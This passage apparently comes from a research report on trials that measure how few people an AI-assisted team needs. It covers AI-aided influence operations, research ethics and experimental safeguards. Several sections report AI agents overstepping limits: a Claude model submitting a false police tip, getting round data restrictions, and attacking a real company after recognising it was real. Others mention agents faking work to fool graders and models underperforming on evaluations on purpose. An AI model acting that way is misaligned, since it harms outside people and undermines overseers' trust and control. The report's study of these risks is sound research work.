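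Operators can hand the checking to other agents, but the results have been mixed. In Project Vend, the agent acting as chief executive approved nearly everything. In Shen and colleagues' news task, one agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had designed a more balanced system itself. Fixed procedures helped more in Project Vend, and warnings from honest agents helped more in Vaid's networks. An operator could also use a different model as the checker, since it may not make the same mistakes.

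Agents that fake work can mislead the graders of a headcount trial just as they can mislead an operator. If graders only check whether a delivery plan looks complete, they will count faked work as done, and the small team will seem to replace more people than it does. Graders should therefore trace a random sample of each group's claims back to the evidence, for example by confirming that a depot actually received an order logged as received.

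## What do AI-assisted influence operations show about small teams?

Influence operations that use AI can publish more articles and write more natural English, but no public account of one establishes how many people the AI replaced. These operations are still useful evidence because, unlike the trials and AI-run shops described so far, they are real operations that have to stay secret and deal with opponents.

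### How many people it took before AI

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg, ran the best-documented influence operation from before language models. Its employees posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. In its *Indictment* (2018), the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia alleged that the IRA employed hundreds of people, with more than 80 on its American project by July 2016. "Specialists" ran fake accounts in day and night shifts to match American time zones, while other departments handled graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, computing and finance. Two employees also toured at least nine US states in 2014 to gather intelligence.

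The usual figure for the whole staff, about 400, is a 2015 press estimate that appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. A small team that matched the American campaign would therefore have done the work of 80 to 400 people. The number is above 80 if the American project also used the graphics, computing and finance staff, but the public records don't show how much of their time went to it.

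The budget is no better as a guide. The Senate committee puts the IRA's costs at about $1.25 million a month, but according to the indictment this sum covered all of Project Lakhta, a larger program that also targeted people in Russia and other countries. In a *Criminal Complaint* against the project's chief accountant, FBI agent David Holt (2018) puts its actual spending in 2016 at about $12 million, or $1 million a month. The IRA's best-paid writers, who posted in English, earned roughly $1,000 a month, so 400 people on that wage would have cost about $400,000 a month. Even if AI had replaced all of them for free, Project Lakhta would still have spent about 60 percent as much.

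Estimates of what each employee produced differ even more. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the 400 employees published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their height, or about 2.5 each. But one former employee described a quota per shift of 15 posts and 150 to 200 comments. The two figures probably cover different material, since much of the staff's work was in Russian. An operator with AI who published 1,000 items in a week would match all 400 employees by the first figure, but only about one employee working five shifts by the second.

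### Four campaigns that used AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The other three campaigns in the table come from reports by OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence and publishes its findings. Its most recent reports are *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026).

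| Campaign | Known staff | Known output | Furthest known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly (Russia, 2023) | Unknown | 22,889 articles in eight months | Tens of thousands of people repeated one false story |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia, 2026) | Unknown number of operators, plus paid local researchers | More than 60 articles, plus forged documents | News stories in Peru and Poland |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran, 2025 to 2026) | Unknown | Almost 100 articles, plus batches of comments | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
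| "Data Center Bandwagon" (China, 2026) | Unknown | Comments and images | Nothing significant beyond its own activity |

DC Weekly allows the clearest comparison of work before and after AI. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Its operators then started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant and to score possible stories by importance, and daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operators hiring more people.

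If the staff stayed the same size and output is proportional to staff, ten people with AI did what 24 would have done without it. But rewriting an article is a different job from copying it. The site published about 94 articles a day. If copying one takes five minutes, one person could have run the site before AI. If rewriting one by hand takes half an hour, the same number would need about six people. AI may therefore have done the work of five extra people, whom the operators might not have hired without it.

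In Dark Clark, people did most of the visible work. The operators used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired researchers there and paid their salaries (Lautman, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, 2026). OpenAI believes these researchers didn't know they were working for Russians. The company says they appear to have produced most of the center's original content (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

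The operators themselves mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. AI may have spared them from hiring a clerk or a translator, but it didn't replace the staff in Latin America.

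A front organization can also operate without researchers. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel that credited academics with work they hadn't written, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lautman adds that much of the research was copied. Estimating headcount from the number of articles would treat the think tank and the Social Research Center as equals, although only the Center had people doing research.

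The Iranian operators wrote under the names of seven invented journalists, and about six of their articles appeared each month between July 2025 and October 2026. One experienced writer could produce that many without AI, so the campaign is weak evidence that AI replaced a large staff. AI may instead have replaced a scarce skill. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

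Large organizations use AI for this work too. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI thought the reports pointed to a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but the user could still get help editing the status reports.

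AI could also increase the number of small operations without shrinking any of the large ones. An investigator at the disinformation-detection company Alethea says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. Ten new firms of five people each would add 50 people to the industry, even if each firm did work that once took 20 people.

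### More content and more readers

In 2024, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo argued that AI helps propagandists write and translate but doesn't solve their main problem, getting content in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranian campaign supports this. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread into public discussion, and it gave the campaign's hundred or so articles a 4. The campaign's social media comments, which AI can produce in almost unlimited numbers, drew few likes or replies and got only a 2.

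Dark Clark reached category 5, the highest OpenAI has given any operation it disrupted. The operators claimed to have tricked schools in Lima into holding events about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against trusting the operators' reports of success.

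OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed since 2024, those that get their content into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. To do that, operators have to convince editors, and AI can now help. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to draft their pitches. Distribution may therefore be less of an obstacle than it was when Nimmo described it, though editors still had to accept the pitches.

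DC Weekly's thousands of rewritten articles made up most of its extra output, and probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. The site's most successful story was a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated. It was one of more than a dozen invented stories that Wack and colleagues call carefully crafted. The campaign might have done just as well if five operators had produced the same invented stories with half as many rewritten articles.

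Experiments on persuasion start after the distribution problem has been solved, because participants agree to read what the researchers give them. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that DC Weekly had published before it adopted AI and ten from afterwards. People agreed more with an article's main claim after reading it, whichever period it came from. The later articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible. Wack and colleagues see this as support for an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

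These results matter for measuring headcount because they suggest that AI increased the site's output without lowering its quality. They don't measure how many minds the site changed. Suppose each article persuades one in ten of its readers. A thousand articles with five readers each then persuade 500 people, while a single article with 50,000 readers persuades 5,000. A team would have to use AI to write 10,000 of the little-read articles to match the widely read one.

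The volume of posts could still matter, because it lets a campaign repeat its claims. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times, and that campaigns have long exploited this by posting identical messages from many accounts. AI can word each copy differently, so they look like different people's opinions. This would help a small team imitate a crowd, as long as real users see the messages.

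DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear how far any of this changes public opinion. Researchers also still disagree about the effect of the human baseline, the IRA, whose content reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Nobody can yet calculate, therefore, how many IRA employees an AI-assisted team matches in political effect.

Hackers don't need an audience, so AI may save more labor in cyber operations than in influence operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. By the staffing formula given earlier, that would let a group shrink to between a fifth and a tenth of its size at best. Anthropic published no staff numbers. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so the number of targets is as poor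 a measure of results as the number of posts is in an influence campaign. Bot Mutiny also mentions a report of an attacker, apparently working alone, who used Claude agents and a security-testing tool against several South Korean banks, but the number of people such an attack would have taken without AI is unknown.

### What the detected cases leave out

We know about these operations because someone caught them, and the undetected ones may be quite different. Small teams are probably harder to catch, as the earlier calculations on secrecy suggest. Suppose there are 100 operations, half with 5 people and half with 100, and each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing their operation. Investigators would find about 32 of the large operations but only two or three of the small ones. Someone who looked only at the exposed operations would conclude that more than 90 percent of all operations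 were large, when the true share is half.

Using AI can also make an operation easier to detect. Some of DC Weekly's articles contained GPT-3 output about its instructions, which helped researchers work out when and how the operators used it. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, but not what they type into an open-weight model on their own computers. Exposed operations may therefore include a disproportionate number that used commercial AI carelessly. The most successful operations may be missing too, or they may be overrepresented because a false story that reaches Congress attracts investigators.

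A single AI company also sees only part of what an operation does. Lautman cites an investigation that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude in the records of Politology, a Russian network that may be connected to Dark Clark. If an operation wrote its reports with one model and its propaganda with another company's model, the first company would conclude that the operation used AI mostly for paperwork. This could partly explain OpenAI's finding that Dark Clark's operators seldom used ChatGPT to create campaign content, though there is no evidence that they used another model.

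Staff numbers for these campaigns are often guesses or cover more than the campaign itself. Politology had more than 60 Russian operatives, according to leaked documents that Lautman describes. Comparing that figure with the IRA's 80 or more employees wouldn't show whether AI had reduced the staff needed, because the 60 worked across Africa and Latin America, many of them recruited journalists and local contacts, and OpenAI couldn't establish that Politology ran Dark Clark. The number of banned accounts doesn't show staff size either, since one person can have several accounts or share one with others.

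OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it catches propagandists and in describing ChatGPT's contribution as modest. It was itself one of the likely targets of a Chinese campaign covered in its June 2026 report, since accounts connected to that campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. Journalists checked the published articles and posts in several of these cases, but outsiders can't check the private conversations from which OpenAI infers what the operators used AI for.

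### What a report would need to contain

To calculate a headcount equivalent, researchers would need to know how many people worked on an operation and for how many hours. As with Maven, the count should include outside help, in this case freelancers, translators and the staff of front organizations, even if they didn't know whom they were working for. The IRA also had unwitting helpers, Americans whom its employees persuaded to organize and promote rallies.

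The report should divide these hours by type of work, such as research, writing, translation, handling accounts, contacting editors and reporting to superiors. It should state which of these tasks AI did and how much of that work people had to correct. It should measure output by counting distinct items of a stated quality, so that rewordings of one comment aren't counted separately. Someone other than the operators should measure the audience.

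A baseline is the hardest thing to obtain. The IRA is a poor one for most of these campaigns because it used other platforms, had other goals, and operated when social media companies were looking for it less. The best baseline would be the same operation shortly before it adopted AI. DC Weekly allows that comparison, which makes it very informative even though its staff numbers are missing.

Suppose an operation's records show that 20 people produced 100 articles a week for 50,000 readers before AI, and that 8 people now produce 120 articles a week for 40,000 readers. If output is proportional to staff, the 8 people do the work of 24 earlier staff measured by articles, but only 16 measured by readers. The substitution ratio is therefore 3 for articles and 2 for readers. If the records omit four local researchers hired after the operation adopted AI, the true staff is 12 and the ratios fall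 to 2 and about 1.3.

American investigators have obtained such records before. Project Lakhta's chief accountant kept itemized monthly budgets covering salaries, advertising, computing and payments to activists. If investigators obtained similar records from an operation that used AI, they could combine them with the AI company's logs of who used its models, when and for what. The company could supply totals from those logs, such as hours of use for translation or internal reports, without publishing prompts that another operation could copy.

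## What may researchers simulate, and what should they publish?

An experiment that uses only harmless tasks can still hurt people. A volunteer may suffer in an abusive role, workers at a depot outside the study may act on a false order, and someone planning harm may copy the best team's methods years after the study ends. Researchers have to consider these dangers separately, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

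Most research ethics starts from the Belmont Report, which a US government commission issued in 1979, after the Tuskegee study became public. Its principles are respect for persons (mainly informed and voluntary consent), beneficence (keeping risks low and making sure the benefits justify them) and justice (sharing the burdens and benefits fairly). The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 for research on computers and networks, adds respect for law and the public interest. Under its guidelines, researchers should also consider everyone a study could affect, including people who never take part.

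The main requirement for participants is consent. If a boss signs up a whole relief agency, its employees aren't really free to refuse, so researchers should let people decline without their employer finding out. Participants should also know that the study is partly about how few people a power grab would need, because some who would gladly plan relief deliveries may not want to contribute to that. Justice is also a reason not to recruit only people who badly need the money.

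Outsiders, such as a customs officer who receives an invented query, haven't agreed to take part in the experiment. Researchers should therefore keep them out of it, and they need permission from whoever runs any service they use.

People who might one day live under a ruler who used the results can't consent to the research, and ethics boards often don't consider them. Under US federal rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A university could therefore properly approve a trial measuring how few people can do an organization's work with AI without anyone asking whether a dictator could use the results. Hong and colleagues addressed this gap in their laboratory trial of biology novices by having an advisory board as well as an ethics board. The advisory board, made up of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, assessed the risks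 of publishing and then authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it, so it wasn't fully independent.

### An experiment on strangers

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and reward replies that change it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as people, including a victim of statutory rape, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content.

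A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had consented.

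The team told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first saw no reason to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university announced stricter reviews.

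The researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, and said that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. Their draft reported that AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. But OpenAI had already tested persuasion using posts from the same forum, and in that test its models' replies were shown only to human evaluators in a closed setting. The covert experiment was more realistic, but it involved thousands of people without their consent and produced little usable knowledge because its results never went through normal publication.

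The researchers also had a well-known warning in a 2014 study by Facebook and academic co-authors, for which Facebook had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds without asking them. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, and two of them cited the Facebook study as an ethical failure.

Several tempting versions of the proxy tasks would fail for the same reasons. A flood campaign could post as invented neighbors on a real local forum, or an analysis cell could profile real activists from their posts. A team could also hire writers through a front organization, as the Dark Clark operators did. Each version would deceive, watch or put to work people who haven't agreed to take part.

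Using only volunteers makes a study somewhat less realistic, because people who know they are in a study may read messages more carefully. This matters less for measuring headcount than for measuring persuasion, as long as careful reading reduces the results of the AI-assisted team and the large organization by the same proportion.

### Abusive roles

In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid college-age men $15 a day and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The guards humiliated the prisoners, deprived them of sleep and locked some in a closet. Zimbardo released five prisoners early and ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks.

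Consent did little to protect the prisoners in the Stanford prison experiment. Philip Zimbardo, who ran the experiment, also played the prison's superintendent, so the person responsible for the prisoners' welfare had a reason to keep the prison running. When one prisoner wanted to leave, Zimbardo offered him protection from the guards if he would inform on the others. The prisoner then told the others that nobody could quit. The experiment ended after Christina Maslach, a psychologist from outside the project, objected to what she saw. In 2019, the historian Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives that Zimbardo's team had coached the guards, which made the experiment poor evidence about how roles change people.

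A headcount trial shouldn't ask volunteers to play secret police officers who threaten informers, or managers who punish staff for refusing orders. It also shouldn't reward members of a group for reporting on each other's private conversations. Setting the trial in a fictional country would not make these tasks acceptable, because real people would still be threatened, punished or informed on. Volunteers could analyze reports from invented informers, since no participant would be the target.

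Some researchers will still want to study obedience, which the basic experiment leaves out. Jerry Burger's 2009 version of Stanley Milgram's experiments suggests a less harmful way to do this. Milgram had told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In one version, 33 of 40 continued past 150 volts, the point where the supposed victim first demanded to be let out, and 26 of those 33 went on to the maximum. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts because what they did there largely predicted whether they would go on to the maximum. A headcount trial could similarly record whether a participant agrees to start drafting an unlawful order, and stop before there is an order or a victim.

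### Live systems

AI agents can harm outsiders even when researchers don't intend to involve any. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

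On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test that involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

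The police first heard about the tip when Anthropic contacted them on October 7. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

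A headcount trial would run many agents at once, so even rare accidents would become likely. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of submitting something harmful in each task. In the earlier example, 256 agents complete 10,240 tasks in a week, so the chance of at least one harmful submission that week is about 64 percent.

A list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard because researchers have to anticipate every action they should forbid. Listing the few addresses that agents may reach, and hosting copies of those services inside the experiment, is safer. The relief planners could use saved web pages about customs rules, a simulated mail server and invented depots. The experiment would be less realistic, since saved pages go out of date and real officials reply in unexpected ways.

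An exercise with a fictional target can still harm real systems if the test environment isn't fully isolated. According to GovTech, a contractor mistakenly left an internet connection open during a hacking exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after recognizing that the system was real. Anthropic later edited a transcript from these incidents to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Researchers therefore can't rely on telling a model what is real. They should check invented names against company registers and use web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

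Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A trial needs all three steps, since an alert alone may arrive after a message has gone out.

### What a successful trial teaches

If five operators match a hundred people, the researchers will also know how the operators divided the work, what instructions they gave the agents and how they caught errors. A relief agency could use these methods to reach more towns, but a junta could also use them to run a ministry with fewer people who might object. The operators will also have become better at working this way.

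Businesses are already trying to do more work with fewer people, and they spend far more on this than any research group could. General advice, such as how often to check an agent's stock records, would therefore probably spread even if researchers didn't publish it. Publishing is riskier when a trial shows how to combine several kinds of work in a way that businesses have little reason to try. It is also riskier to publish a list of the jobs in a ministry that still depend on people, because the list would show a plotter whom to recruit, though it would also show the ministry's defenders whom to protect.

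The score could also cause harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says researchers have repeatedly found that tests of AI are easy to game. A public ranking would encourage developers to train for the test, because a seller of office software would want to advertise that its model replaces 120 people. If a law applied once a model matched a certain number of people, developers would instead have a reason to make their models do badly. Researchers can help guard against both by keeping some tasks secret and checking for large gaps between scores on the secret and published tasks. If teams using a model match 100 people on the published task but only 40 on a secret one of similar difficulty, the developer may have trained the model on the published task. A secret task would not reveal that a developer had made its model do badly on both.

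### The case for measuring anyway

Without public trials, mostly insiders will know how much a small group can do with AI. AI companies, militaries and intelligence agencies can run this experiment on their own staff, and Forethought expects AI-enabled coups to come from these same institutions. Legislators, courts and journalists would have to rely on claims they can't check, like the one about Maven. Secrecy might slow down amateurs, but it would do little to stop the people best placed to seize power.

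Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, faced a related choice in 2023, when it considered paying for better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. The staff member in charge thought the measurements would speed up AI development, for example by attracting investment, but that the warnings they provided would justify this. She also worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic may take it even if most think it harmful. If ten groups could each publish a dangerous result, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one published it.

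She therefore asked 47 senior people working full-time on extreme risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. Thirty replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 53 percent of the 47 would have been positive or leaned positive. But 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

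Two of those 11 explained their doubts. Nate Soares had no idea overall, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous abilities. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought the answer depended on the projects. He objected mainly to spending millions of dollars on training more capable agents.

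The survey supports measuring AI in general, but it is weaker evidence for headcount trials. The respondents all worked on AI risk, so they may value warnings more than most people do. They were mainly weighing faster AI progress against better information, whereas a headcount trial could directly help someone who wants to govern with fewer people. Soares's doubt about acting on the results also applies here, so researchers should say before the trial who could act on a high result and what they could do.

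### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | A team practicing a whole operation | Nobody measures the work of joining the parts |
| Fictional setting | Harm to real people and companies | Less realistic tasks |
| Independent review | Researchers approving their own risks | Delay |
| Stopping rules | Harm that continues while staff debate it | Incomplete results |
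| Staged disclosure | Misuse before others can prepare | Early readers gain an advantage |
| Political neutrality | Partisan use of the trial | Elections remain largely untested |

Hong and colleagues separated their tasks so that the cells, DNA and viruses in one step didn't lead to those in the next. Participants practiced the skills involved in making a virus but never made a dangerous one. The researchers acknowledge that the trial therefore can't show whether novices could complete a whole project. This limitation would matter more in a headcount trial, because fitting the parts together is one of the main reasons large organizations need people. A reasonable compromise is to let each team run a complete relief job, with all its coordination, but never have one team combine a campaign, a supply operation and an analysis cell to pursue a political goal.

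Independent review is probably less of a burden than many researchers fear. Bo and colleagues asked 93 AI safety and ethics researchers how much various obstacles had affected their research with people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Complying with ethics rules averaged 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. But some people in companies and nonprofits said they had no formal ethics review. Such groups could work with a university or pay an outside board, as Hong and colleagues did. The Zurich case shows that reviewers also need the power to say no, and that researchers should return to them whenever the plan changes.

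Someone outside the research team should be able to stop the trial, and researchers should keep stopped teams in the results. Suppose 12 AI-assisted teams average 70 points, and an automatic monitor stops four others at 30 points each because their AI agents misbehaved. The average is 60 with the stopped teams and 70 without them, so if researchers left them out, the agents' misbehavior would make AI look more useful. The researchers could report both figures, since a real plotter might have let the agents continue.

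Staged disclosure works less well here than in computer security, where researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Researchers who give a headcount result only to the government or the AI company may be informing the people most able to abuse it. They should instead brief several institutions that can check each other, such as a legislature's opposition members, a court administration and a foreign safety institute, and set a publication date that none of them can move.

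Longview Philanthropy warned applicants that work on power concentration could be misinterpreted and politicized. Besides choosing a neutral topic such as floods, researchers can reduce that risk by refusing party money, publishing the main analysis plan beforehand and using the same plan whoever is in government. These precautions would leave them knowing little about how AI changes the staffing of a real election campaign, though lawful campaigns could let outsiders study their records after a vote.

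### What can stay secret

Researchers can withhold the operators' exact instructions, the software that coordinates the agents and the full transcripts, because readers don't need them to check whether five people matched a hundred. Researchers can still publish the size of every group, the hours worked, the computing budget, the exact model and safeguards, the rules for assigning and scoring groups, and each group's score. Outsiders could then recalculate the headcount equivalent and see how much it depends on one unusually bad organization. Hong and colleagues made their analysis plan and code public, even though their subject was sensitive.

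Outsiders still couldn't tell from these numbers whether the scores were genuine. Independent reviewers should see everything under a confidentiality agreement, regrade a random sample of the work and repeat a few of the small-team runs. The researchers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. If the researchers release the files five years later, anyone can use the code to confirm that the files are the originals.

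People affected by an accident should get more detail than the public. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the impact really was minimal. But Anthropic told the Philadelphia police what had happened, so the police could look up the tip in their own records and confirm where it had ended up.
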